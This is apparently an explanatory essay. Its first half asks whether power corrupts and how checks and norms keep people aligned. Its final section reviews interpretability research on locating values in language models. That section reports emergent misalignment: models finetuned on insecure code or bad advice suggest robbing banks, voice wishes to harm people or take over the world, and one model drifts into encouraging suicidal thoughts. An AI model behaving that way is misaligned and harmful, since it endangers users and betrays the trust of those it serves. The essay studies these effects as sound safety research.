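Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, randomly assigned 162 business students to lead one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default the leader received 220 points, worth real money, and each follower 190. A generous option cost the leader 10 points and gave each follower 20 more. A selfish option gave the leader 50 more but took 60 from the followers in total. Some leaders had a fourth, very selfish option, which gave them 150 more and took 180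 from the followers. The researchers counted having three followers, or having the fourth option, as more power.

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, later ran the same game with 149 leaders at another European university. The table gives the share who chose a selfish or very selfish option. The first column of results comes from a statistical model and the second from a simple count.

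| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

In both experiments, leaders behaved more selfishly when they had the fourth option. Having extra followers mattered only in the first. But the effect of the fourth option was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues added back leaders from sessions so small that followers might not have been anonymous. The researchers suggest that leaders who could identify their followers may have treated them better.

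Bendahan and colleagues also tested whether leaders would break a norm they had endorsed themselves. Before the students knew who would lead, they said which option a responsible leader should choose, and about 3% picked the selfish one. Then 168 leaders each made 15 decisions. After five rounds, a randomly chosen group of leaders got two more followers, and after ten rounds that group also got the very selfish option. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness, 47% of those whose power stayed low never acted selfishly in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power. Leaders who scored high for honesty on a personality test were less selfish at first, but honesty did not clearly protect them from the effect of power. That effect was stronger in leaders with more testosterone.

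These results, often taken to show that power corrupts, don't test the second premise as stated, because no follower in either experiment could resist or punish. Even the low-power leaders were free of any check. The 47% who kept to their norm did so without enforcement. For the others, the number of people they controlled and the amount they could take changed.

Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's satisfaction roughly as

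money received − *φ* × (amount taken beyond what the norm allows)

They propose that *φ*, the discomfort of breaking the norm, shrinks as power grows. But leaders might behave the same way even if their discomfort stayed constant. Suppose breaking the norm at all feels as bad to a leader as losing 100 points. She will refuse to break it for a gain of 50, but if more power raises the gain to 150, she will break it, even though her character hasn't changed. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by taking the extra power away again. If leaders went back to treating their followers well, the larger gains would be the likelier cause.

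*Selfish to the Masses* describes an experiment with 640 students that also suggests the amount at stake matters. Half the students could take up to half of the earnings of 16 others, or about €100. More than half of them took the maximum, over 80% took at least a third, and almost everyone took something. Yet the same people gave money away in dictator games, where the recipient couldn't retaliate either.

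The researchers suggest as an explanation that people weigh their own gain against the inequality it creates. Someone who keeps all 10 units in a dictator game gains 10 and has 100% of the money while the other player has none, a gap of 100 percentage points. A robber who takes half from 16 people with 10 units each gains 80, eight times as much. The robber then has 90 of the 170 units, or 53%, and each victim has about 3%, so the gap is only about 50 percentage points.

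*Less power or powerless?* (2008) used a modified ultimatum game to vary how well the recipient could resist. People offered less as the recipient's power fell, consistent with the second premise. But when the recipient had no power at all, they offered more again, because they felt responsible for someone helpless. The recipients didn't foresee this and wanted as much power as they could get. Feeling responsible for the powerless evidently has limits, since it did little for the robbers' victims.

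### Who gets power, and who gives it up

Random assignment matters in these experiments because, outside the laboratory, dishonest people may be more likely to seek power. Suppose 5% of a population is ruthless, and ruthless people are ten times as likely as others to pursue and win high office. There would then be 50 ruthless office-holders for every 95 others, so about a third would be ruthless even if power changed nobody. A long list of tyrants is therefore weak evidence about what an ordinary person would do with the same power.

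Some rulers have also given up power they could probably have kept. George Washington resigned his command of the army in 1783 and left the presidency in 1797 after two terms, though no law limited him to two. Nelson Mandela stepped down in 1999 after one term as president of South Africa, although the constitution allowed him a second. Both men cared about their reputations and had to deal with legislatures and rivals, so their restraint wasn't purely internal. But others in similar positions have held on to power, which suggests character made some difference.

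No human ruler has been completely free of checks. A dictator needs soldiers who will obey, officials who will collect taxes and guards who won't kill him. We can learn from history how people behave when checks are weak, but no person has ever been in the position of an agent that needed nobody's cooperation. This makes the third premise plausible, but it also means that nobody knows how well human values would last in that position.

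### The people who do the checking

People have to carry out the resistance and punishment that the first premise presents as an alternative to inner values, and whether they do so can depend on their own values. For example, a New York official who took the plates off an ambassador's car could have accepted a bribe instead.

Steven Byrnes pursues this point in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (December 2025). He asks readers to imagine designing a society for a population in which anyone might be a thief and any group might be conspiring against the rest. Each safeguard needs people to run it, and those people need watching too. A burglar alarm is no use if the company that installs it is working with burglars. The people who control the weapons could agree to set their own taxes to zero, and those who count the votes could sell the result. Byrnes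 thinks no society has ever had rules that would survive such a population. He also thinks checks and balances alone can't explain why some countries are well run, since a deeply corrupt country doesn't become like Switzerland when outsiders give it a good constitution.

His explanation is that about 99% of people want to follow and enforce norms for their own sake. They want this largely because of approval reward, a motive he doesn't expect future AI systems to have by default. If 99% of police officers, judges and tax inspectors are honest, they have a fair chance of catching the rest. People then take for granted the motive that sustains norms and institutions, so they come to see them as self-enforcing.

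How well a check works depends heavily on the people who operate it. Suppose that three officials must each approve a payment, and that a fraudulent one goes through only if all three are corrupt. If 1% of officials are corrupt and the three are chosen independently, all three will be corrupt one time in a million. If half are corrupt, the same rule fails one time in eight.

The 99% figure is Byrnes's own estimate. People who want to follow a norm may still break it when following it would mean giving up too much. Four in five of the students who gained power broke a norm they had endorsed shortly before. Where bribery is customary, a motive to follow norms may also support bribery. In the models of punishment described earlier, largely self-interested people can keep a norm going once everyone expects punishment. Byrnes's argument applies best to misconduct by the people who punish others,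 since they may have nobody left to fear.

Values and checks probably depend on each other. A judge who would refuse $1,000 but accept $1 million behaves honestly as long as nobody can offer her a million. Limits on what any one judge can decide make such an offer less likely, and her honesty in turn helps limit other people's power. If those limits disappeared, she might become corrupt without any change in her values.

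The first premise is therefore too simple, because other people's values are part of what keeps people in check. But a weaker version of the conclusion still holds. Values strong enough for a judge with limited powers may be too weak for an agent with no superiors and far more to gain. Such an agent would need values more like those of the 19% of powerful leaders who never acted selfishly, and probably stronger ones, since those leaders were students who gave up only about $20.

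## Whether a distributed mechanism can have a coherent account

A judge may stay honest only while limits on her power keep large bribes away, and those limits may last only while enough other people are honest. When causes depend on one another in this way, it is tempting to conclude that nobody can say where human alignment comes from. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. A coherent account of human alignment must name the place that implements it.
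2. No gene, brain region or institution is both necessary and sufficient for it.
3. Therefore, human alignment has no coherent account.

The premise about necessity and sufficiency is almost certainly true. Voles bond without the oxytocin receptor, people with prefrontal damage still make some effort for others, and people cooperated before there were states. But the premise holds for most things that have several causes. *Varieties of Parity* (Stegmann 2012) quotes Susan Oyama's 1985 remark that no single influence on a developing organism is sufficient for any of its properties. A fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat, and none is enough alone, yet chemists have a coherent account of fire. The sceptic's conclusion therefore depends on the demand for a single place where alignment is implemented.

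### Taking a capacity apart

In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson examine two fallible rules of thumb that biologists use to find mechanisms. Decomposition means separating a system into its functional and structural components, and localization means assigning particular functions to particular structures. The sceptic, like the neuroscientists who hoped to find a moral brain region, tries to localize a whole capacity without decomposing it first.

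Zoh, Chang and Crockett (2021), in *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation*, describe a woman in a park who is about to eat a sandwich when a homeless man asks her for money for a meal. She has no cash. Whether she gives him the sandwich depends on how much she wants it, how much it would help him and how guilty she would feel if she refused. It may also depend on whether people in that country expect one another to help strangers, and on whether she is trying to impress a date. The researchers divide this decision among four brain networks. One represents good and bad outcomes for oneself and others, another works out what people are thinking, and a third represents norms and adjusts the value of the outcomes to fit them. They propose that a fourth chooses between norms that conflict.

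None of these networks is generous by itself, since a con artist also has to work out what other people want and think. If neuroscientists explained the woman's generosity by finding a generous brain region, they would still have to explain the region's generosity, so a useful explanation has to break generosity down into parts that aren't generous themselves. Some of those parts may be outside the brain. An account of how hungry strangers get fed would have to include things like the local custom and the date.

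Bechtel and Richardson also discuss explanations that appeal only to the interactions between simple components, without giving each component a separate function. The population of hare hunters can be explained this way. Nobody has the job of preventing stag hunting. Each person hunts hare because the others do, and that is enough to explain why the pattern lasts. An account can therefore be coherent even when no function can be localized in a particular component.

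### Rooms, cubicles and people

Decomposition works best when the parts don't affect one another too strongly. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and poorly insulated partitions dividing each room into cubicles. In his illustrative figures, heat flows between neighbouring cubicles at a rate of 100 if they share a room and 1 or 2 if they don't.

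Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Simon draws two general conclusions:

- In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others.
- In the long run, each depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough.

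If human groups are like this, researchers can study a person's choices this week while treating the group's norms as fixed. They can also study how norms change over a century without tracking every person. Some evidence fits this, such as Baum and Richerson's experiments, in which about four of the ten students had to punish to make defection pointless, and it didn't matter which four. But an aggregate is a poor guide when one person has great power, because a country's future may then depend on whether a particular president agrees to leave office.

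The blog post *Complex systems* (2011) objects that societies aren't neatly nested. A business lobby can influence both a government department and a healthcare system without being part of the state. Simon could reply that he identifies social subsystems by who interacts with whom, and doesn't require one to contain another. He also accepts exceptions, such as consumption, which is strongly linked to most other parts of the economy.

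Approval may be a similar exception in human alignment. If Byrnes is right that people imagine an audience thousands of times a day, the group's norms affect each person strongly and constantly, unlike the slow leak of heat through a good wall. The norms still change slowly, because one person usually has much less effect on them. A psychologist studying someone for a week can treat the norms as constant but still has to take them into account.

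### Removing one cause at a time

Removing a cause is the usual way to find out what it contributes, but the results can be very misleading when two causes work together.

Suppose employees file honest expense claims only because an honest auditor has the authority to check them. If the company abolishes that authority, fraud increases. If it keeps the authority but gives the job to someone who takes bribes, fraud increases just as much. The auditor's authority and her character therefore each appear to be responsible for all of the employees' honesty.

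Suppose, by contrast, that a shop has an honest cashier and a camera over the till. If the owner switches off the camera, no money goes missing. If he instead leaves it on and replaces the cashier with a thief who is afraid of being caught, no money goes missing either. Neither the camera nor the cashier's character appears responsible for any of the honesty when only one is removed, although the till would soon be empty if both were missing.

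Neither cause is sufficient in the company, and neither is necessary in the shop, so both cases satisfy the sceptic's premise about necessity and sufficiency. Yet each has a complete and simple account. The company needs both causes, and the shop needs at least one. An investigator could discover this by testing all four combinations, but not by removing one cause at a time.

### Why causes don't have percentage shares

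The question of how much good behaviour is due to character and how much to enforcement may have no answer. Lewontin (2006, first published 1974) explains the problem with such questions in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. If two men each lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays all the bricks, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick doesn't tell us who contributed more.

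In the case of the New York diplomats, how much of the fall in unpaid parking tickets we attribute to norms and how much to enforcement depends on which we count first. In a simplified version, diplomats whose home norms tolerate illegal parking average 50 unpaid tickets without enforcement. Stricter home norms alone would reduce this to 10, enforcement alone to 0.6, and both together to 0.12, a total fall of 49.88. If we count enforcement first, it accounts for 49.4 of the fall, or 99%, and norms account for 1%. If we count norms first, they account for 40, or 80%, and enforcement accounts for 20%.

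Taking logarithms would help because it turns effects that multiply into effects that add, so norms would have a share of about 27% in either order. But that is a share of the fall in the logarithm of the number of tickets, which is of little interest to people affected by illegal parking.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by dividing up the differences between people, as twin studies do. Lewontin argues that this answers another question, and that the answer holds only for one population at one time. Imagine an office where everyone owes $10 a week for coffee. Half the staff always pay. The other half pay only in weeks when someone is watching the box, which is half of the weeks. Payments then vary as follows:

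| | Watched | Unwatched |
|---|---|---|
| Principled staff | $10 | $10 |
| Opportunists | $10 | $0 |

The variance of these four equally common payments is 18.75. A standard analysis of variance attributes a third of it to character, a third to watching and a third to their interaction. Character's share falls to 5% in an office where someone watches the box in 90% of weeks, and rises to 82% in one where someone watches in only 10%, even though the staff are equally honest in all three offices.

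Holding one cause constant can increase the variation. If nobody ever watches the box, half the staff pay $10 and half pay nothing, and the variance rises from 18.75 to 25. Lewontin makes this point against the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had described genetic variance as the variation that would be left if everyone's environment were the same.

Lewontin recommends studying the table itself instead. Biologists call a table that gives the outcome for every combination of genes and environment a norm of reaction ("norm" here has nothing to do with approval). The shares can be read as facts about how the causes work only in the special case where the effects add up, so that watching changes everyone's payments by the same amount. Northcott argues further that analysis of variance is the wrong tool for measuring the strength of a cause.

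The share of variation attributed to genes may also reflect how other people behave. In Lewontin's example, genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and the victims earn less. A twin study would count the resulting differences in income as heritable, although they would disappear if employers stopped discriminating.

### Four positions

Some people think human alignment comes mainly from people's social motives, with norms and institutions keeping those motives on course. Byrnes is close to this view, since he thinks no constitution would survive in a population where anyone might be a thief. Evidence that people treat others decently without enforcement also supports it. But the circuits he proposes could sustain a norm against skinny jeans as easily as one against lying, so they don't determine whom people will be aligned with.

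Hadfield gives institutions the main role. In her view, groups align their members by settling what is acceptable, and individuals contribute the ability to predict and follow what the group decides. This view better explains the large differences between societies, and how quickly diplomats changed their parking habits after the crackdown. But institutions need people to run them, and some diplomatic missions had no unpaid tickets even when nobody could make them pay.

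Each side can point out that good conduct would collapse without the cause it favours. If good conduct needs both causes, both sides are right, and the collapse gives no reason to rank one cause above the other.

A third position rejects the ranking. Developmental systems theory, which Oyama, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray have defended, began as a view of how organisms grow. Its supporters hold that organisms inherit much more than DNA, including nest sites and the songs that young birds learn from their parents, and they don't privilege genes over these other causes. Oyama argues in *Causal Democracy and Causal Contributions in Developmental Systems Theory* (2000) that biologists often treat factors with similar effects on development as though they differed greatly in importance. Applied to human alignment, the theory would put a child's reward circuits, her parents' stories and the local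 court on the same footing.

Stegmann distinguishes seven versions of the claim that genes and other factors are on "the same footing." The mildest is that both are necessary, which nobody disputes. A much stronger version, that both contribute in exactly the same way, is false, and the theory's supporters dismiss it as a caricature. Griffiths and his colleagues defend something in between. They deny that causes divide neatly into genes, which carry the information and control development, and everything else, which merely supplies material.

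Critics reply that causes can still differ in how specific they are. A cell can't copy its DNA without an enzyme that joins the new letters together. But the enzyme will join any of the four letters, so only the letter on the original strand explains why the cell added an A *rather than* a C.

In *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, Weber (2017) argues that this reply needs repair. Kenneth Waters's version singles out the causes that actually vary within a population. But immature red blood cells make only one protein, haemoglobin, so there are no differences between proteins for the genes to explain, yet biologists still give the genes the same role there. Woodward's idea of specificity doesn't require actual variation, but Weber finds it too permissive. He proposes counting only changes that could occur in a biologically normal way. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues add in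 *Measuring causal specificity* that specificity isn't well defined until we say how probable each state of the cause is. So this measure, like a variance share, depends on the range of cases we consider.

In a village where everyone follows the same sharing rule, the rule scores zero for specificity because it doesn't vary. If we count the rules the village could realistically have had, it scores much higher, because each would lead people to divide the food differently. A healthy reward circuit seems more like a power supply. This gives norms a special role in explaining *which* behaviour people treat as acceptable, but the circuits are still just as necessary. It also doesn't require a sharp line between special and ordinary causes, since specificity comes in degrees, as Weber argues elsewhere.

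The remaining position is that "human alignment" names several phenomena, each of which needs its own account. Silk and House (2011), for instance, review generosity, trust, punishment and fairness separately in *Evolutionary Foundations of Human Prosocial Sentiments*. The findings on the cooperative phenotype support this position, since people who contributed more weren't especially willing to punish. The philosopher Lauren Ross gives a more general reason in *Explanation in Biology*. Scientists who haven't agreed on what they mean by something such as consciousness are unlikely to agree on whether anyone has explained it. Separate phenomena can still share parts, since a wish for approval could make the same person generous at a charity dinner and cruel to an outsider.

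### Different contrasts, different answers

Even a well-defined question can have several answers. Ross gives the example of asking why a guinea pig has spots on its trunk. This could mean why its trunk is spotted rather than plain, why the spots are on its trunk rather than its legs, or why this guinea pig has them and another doesn't. A gene might explain one of these differences without explaining the others. Oxygen explains none of them. The animal would die without it, but it makes no difference to whether a living guinea pig has spots.

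If a woman returns a lost wallet, we might ask why she did when a chimpanzee wouldn't, when her neighbour wouldn't, when people in another country seldom do, or when she might have kept it if nobody had seen her pick it up.

According to Silk and House, chimpanzees help others complete tasks, but they don't consistently take the chance to deliver food to another chimpanzee. Capuchins and marmosets do deliver food in similar experiments, although they are more distantly related to us than chimpanzees are. Zoh and colleagues describe clearer differences in how chimpanzees and people work together. Two- and three-year-old children preferred to get food by collaborating, whereas chimpanzees preferred to work alone. At three and a half, children kept working until both partners had their reward. Unlike chimpanzees, children also shared more equally when they had earned something together. Chimpanzees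 punish those who wrong them, but there is no good evidence that they punish on behalf of others.

The most likely explanation is that people inherit abilities to share goals and to learn and enforce norms. The evidence doesn't completely separate these abilities from culture, because the children had grown up with people teaching them norms.

Experimenters can study the effect of observation more directly, since they can compare similar people who are and aren't observed. Silk and House report that players in a trust game sent twice as much money when they knew that later partners would learn how much they had sent. In an ultimatum game, proposers offered more when the experimenters announced each offer to the room, especially if the proposers knew others there. Having other people in the room made no difference when the offers stayed anonymous. Pictures of watching eyes raised payments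 in a university coffee room but had no effect in a trust game, and researchers disagree about how much such subtle cues matter.

People in anonymous dictator games still give money away, so the chance of being seen doesn't fully explain giving. Daniel Batson tested another selfish explanation for helping, that people only want to stop their own distress. His participants watched someone apparently receiving electric shocks and could offer to take the shocks instead. Some would have to keep watching if they refused, while others could look away. If the explanation were right, those who could look away should have helped less. Among people who felt strong empathy, those who could look away generally didn't help less. This counts against the idea that people who feel sympathy usually choose the easiest way to end it, although the participants knew that the experimenters would see whether they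 volunteered.

The best-supported answers to the four questions are different:

| Contrast | Best-supported answer | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and chimpanzees | Inherited abilities to share goals and to learn and enforce norms, which culture builds on | How much of the difference is due to upbringing |
| One person and another in the same society | Genetic differences, together with experiences that siblings mostly don't share | How large each effect is, since one test measures a person poorly |
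| One society and another | Norms and institutions, and the history that led to them | Which historical events mattered |
| Observed and unobserved conduct | Concern for reputation and fear of punishment | Whether people who behave well unobserved have internalised a value or imagine an audience |

### An account or a list

A sceptic could accept every row of this table and still say that it only lists four answers to four questions. To form an account, the answers should involve the same parts, and evidence about one answer should be able to count against another.

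The two answers meet this standard to some extent. If people inherit an ability to learn norms, and societies differ because their norms differ, then children from different societies should behave alike until that ability develops. House and colleagues found roughly this pattern. If six-year-olds had already differed as much as adults, at least one answer would have needed revision.

Together, the answers also imply what should happen when two causes change at once. If norms and the fear of punishment both restrain people, differences between societies should be easiest to see where nobody can punish. Among the diplomats, the gap between countries fell from dozens of tickets a year before the crackdown to less than one afterwards.

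Much less is known about how the brain connects to genes, norms and institutions. Researchers can't yet trace how genetic differences between two people change their brains and then their behaviour, and Byrnes's circuit is still a conjecture. They can therefore predict what will happen if a norm or a penalty changes better than they can explain how people produce the new behaviour. The account is coherent but incomplete, much as breeders' understanding of inherited coat colour was before anyone knew about DNA.

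Experimenters could fill in more of the table of outcomes that Lewontin recommends by testing the same person watched and unwatched, and before and after a move to a society with different norms. Lewontin thought the table was impossible to fill in for complex human traits because nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments, but these tests don't require that. If people who behaved well when unwatched still did so ten years after moving to a place where almost nobody else did, the account should give their values a larger part than the Hadza evidence suggests.

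## Looking for values inside an AI model

Lewontin's table, which shows how the same subject behaves under every combination of conditions, is much easier to fill in for a language model than for a person. Researchers can copy the model, train or instruct each copy differently, ask all the copies the same question and record every step of the computation. They have looked for a model's values in four main places: its weights, directions in its internal activity, the character its developers trained it to play, and the instructions it receives.

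A language model predicts text one piece at a time. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are the numbers it computes, layer by layer, from the weights and the text so far, including any instructions, so they change with every word. Only the weights carry over inside the model from one conversation to the next, so in one sense its lasting values must be in them. But that is about as informative as saying that a person's values are in their brain, and researchers want to know whether something smaller within the model is responsible.

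At each word, a layer's activations form a list of thousands of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a way of moving through that space, for example by adding 2 to the first number for every 1 added to the second. Many researchers think models represent concepts and traits as directions.

### Adding and subtracting a trait

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions that correspond to traits such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It works roughly as follows:

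1. Write some instructions that tell the model to show the trait and others that tell it not to.
2. Ask the model the same questions under both sets of instructions, and record its activations as it answers.
3. Average the activations for each set, and subtract the second average from the first.

The difference is the persona vector, *v*. To steer the model, researchers change its activations, *h*, while it writes:

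new *h* = *h* + *αv*

A positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative *α* weakens it. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 5) in malicious answers and (1, 4) in kind ones. The vector would be (2, 1), and adding it to a typical kind answer would give (3, 5), the malicious average. The vector can also measure how strongly an answer shows the trait. If we multiply each activation by the matching number in the vector and add the results, the malicious average scores 11 and the kind average scores 6. A new answer with activations (3, 4) scores 10, so it looks much more like the malicious ones.

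Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that the same directions shift when instructions ask for a trait, when a conversation contains examples of it and when training data encourages it. Instructions and weights can therefore both produce a trait through the same internal activity, so they are not really rival locations for it. A persona vector can also be a combination of narrower directions. Chen and colleagues could break the one for "evil" down into directions for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

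### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Also in 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered what they called emergent misalignment. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on incorrect car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Good advice on the same subjects had no such effect. They also trained a model only by scoring its answers, giving wrong ones higher scores, and it too became broadly misaligned.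 Because a score contains so little information, they suspect the training drew on something the model had already learned.

To find out what, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training and tested how each one affected the model's answers. They named the feature with the strongest control over misalignment "toxic persona". In ordinary documents, it responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them.

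Wang and colleagues argue that the model learns many characters from its original training text, including nasty ones. Strengthening a nasty character is an easy way to make bad car advice more likely, but it also makes the model more likely to suggest robbing a bank. Marks and colleagues give a similar explanation and support it with an experiment in which the user explicitly asks for insecure code in each training example. Training on the same code then no longer makes the model broadly misaligned, because writing insecure code on request isn't a sign of bad character.

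Wang and colleagues' other results complicate this apparently good evidence for a compact location. Ten features had strong effects, on different kinds of misconduct. Adding the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Each misaligned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the misalignment is broad but uneven. From the model's activations before the narrow training, they could partly predict how bad its answer to a given question would be afterwards.

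Other researchers have compared models that went wrong separately. Soligo and colleagues found that such models have similar misalignment directions, and that a direction from one model can suppress misalignment in another. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, then asked whether the models also use the same components. They trained three copies of a small model on different kinds of bad advice and examined 368 attention heads, the parts that pass information between words. In each copy, they ranked the heads by how far each one pushed the activations in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with what the original model would have computed:

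| Training data | Misaligned answers | With top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Dangerous sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads matter more than random ones, but between a fifth and three-fifths of the misalignment remained without their contribution. The percentages also come from only nine questions, asked 16 times each. The three copies may share these heads because they began as the same model, and models with different origins might use different components.

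### The default character

If bad training can bring out a bad character, ordinary training may produce good conduct by bringing out a good one. Developers train most chatbots to play a helpful "Assistant", and Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the activations of three models. They had each model play 275 roles and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role to get a direction, then found the line along which the roles differed most. In all three models, roles such as reviewer and consultant were at one end of this line, close to the default Assistant, and fantastical roles such as bard and ghost were at the other.

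One of the three models was also available in a version from before its developers trained it as an assistant. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on that version, using the same text, and found nearly the same lines of variation. In that model, at least, training seems to have positioned the Assistant along lines of variation that already existed.

Coding and how-to questions kept the model's activations near the Assistant end of the line, but emotional conversations and those that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings made them drift. In one test, a model talking with a simulated user in distress drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues prevented this by keeping the activations within their normal range along the line. They conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. In this respect, a model's good conduct resembles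 the Hadza's generosity, which depended more on the camp they were in than on what they had given before.

Marks and colleagues ask whether the Assistant is the "locus of agency", meaning whether its traits explain all of the system's goal-directed behavior. At one extreme of the views they describe, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, the model is an alien agent that wears the character as a mask and could take it off.

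One of their experiments suggests that the character's preferences also affect text outside its own replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. When the model completed the user's sentence, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the model before its assistant training typically gave heads and tails about equal chances. The result doesn't require a hidden agent, since training could have made the model less likely to write anything that leads towards harm, whoever is speaking. But it does show that we can't assume everything resembling a preference is in the Assistant's replies.

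### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

These experiments mostly find a location by changing something and watching what the model does. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), an older study of facts, shows why that can mislead. It tested the natural assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it.

Researchers can use a method called causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. A model asked which city the Space Needle is in may assign "Seattle" a probability of 92%. If researchers scramble the model's input for the words "Space Needle", the probability falls to almost nothing. They then restore the original activations in a few layers at a time. If restoring certain layers makes the probability of "Seattle" rise again, those layers seem to carry the fact.

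Hase and colleagues did this for 652 facts that the model GPT-J got right. They also edited the weights in various layers to replace each fact with a false one, such as a different city for the Space Needle. If the assumption were right, edits should have worked best in the layers that tracing identified. But the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at the layer usually edited, and near zero at most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and the tracing results explained only another 0.1%. Edits succeeded almost completely in every layer tested except the last. Even when the researchers designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results did.

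Editing a model's weights can change what it writes about Seattle even if the original fact is stored elsewhere, so the change doesn't show that the fact was in the edited weights. Traits may differ from facts, but the same caution applies to the attention heads in the misaligned models. The misalignment could arise in those heads, or they could be only part of its route to the output.

### Any network, any algorithm

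A more general worry is what it means to find an algorithm in a network at all. Suppose a program adds two numbers and then adds a third. Given 1, 2 and 3, it computes a halfway sum of 3 and then outputs 6. Given 4, 5 and 6, its halfway sum is 9. If we replace the first run's halfway sum with that 9, the program should output 9 + 3 = 12. Researchers who suspect that a network works the same way can transplant part of its activations from the second run into the first and check whether it also outputs 12. If such transplants succeed for many inputs, they say that the network implements the program. This approach is called causal abstraction.

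To make the transplant, researchers need a map that shows which aspect of the activations corresponds to the halfway sum. Most allow only linear maps, in which the sum corresponds to one or more directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this limit, and on fairly weak assumptions, there is a map for every pairing of a network with an algorithm. They also found such maps in practice. One task was to finish sentences like "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a drink to" with the right name. With a flexible enough map, language models that had random weights and had learned nothing passed every transplant test for an algorithm that solves this task.

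This is the triviality objection in a form that is harder to answer. Putnam's rock example failed because nothing in the rock corresponded to what the machine would have done in other circumstances, but Sutter and colleagues' maps pass tests of that kind. Chalmers's further requirement that each part of the computation have its own region would exclude many of these maps, but researchers relaxed it because networks often seem to spread one concept over many neurons. The remaining option is to limit how complicated the map can be, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set the limit. However, they also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so the simplicity of the map may itself be evidence that a network has learned something.

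The linear limit could also be correct. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers had found non-linear representations in small networks, but nobody had yet found a large pretrained language model that represented such a variable non-linearly.

Persona vectors avoid the worst of this problem because they are simple differences between averages and don't rely on a flexible map, but they still need to be compared with chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall that in 2009 neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people, and standard statistics found activity related to the people's emotions. They point out that several popular ways of explaining AI models likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and they want researchers to test each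 finding against explicit alternatives. Haseeb and Tahir's random heads are a modest example of such a test, like the randomly placed lesions that Cui and colleagues used to check brain maps.

### A lever and a value

The toxic persona feature does well on the revised test of mutual manipulability. Subtracting it reduces the misconduct, adding it produces misconduct, and recordings show that it is active when the misconduct occurs. It is probably part of the mechanism that makes these models misbehave, and adjusting it is a useful way to change their behavior, but that doesn't make it a value.

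Adrenaline would pass a similar test. It makes the heart race, drugs that block it slow the heart, and its level rises when someone who is afraid of dogs meets one. But adrenaline doesn't explain why that person fears dogs and not horses. Values, like fears, are about particular things. An honest person has to tell a lie from a mistake, a joke or a line in a play. Steering can't show where a model makes such distinctions, because it adds the same vector whatever the conversation is about. To find what makes a model honest, researchers would need to trace how it detects that a statement would deceive someone and how this changes what it writes. They would also need to check that the process works on unfamiliar subjects and without instructions reminding the model to be honest.

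A feature can also affect alignment in only one direction. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the features whose activity had fallen most after training on bad advice. Strengthening one of them, which is most active where the Assistant's reply begins, reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in every misaligned model. But weakening features of this kind in the original model often did little to make it misaligned. The study therefore distinguishes features that drive misalignment from those that protect against it.

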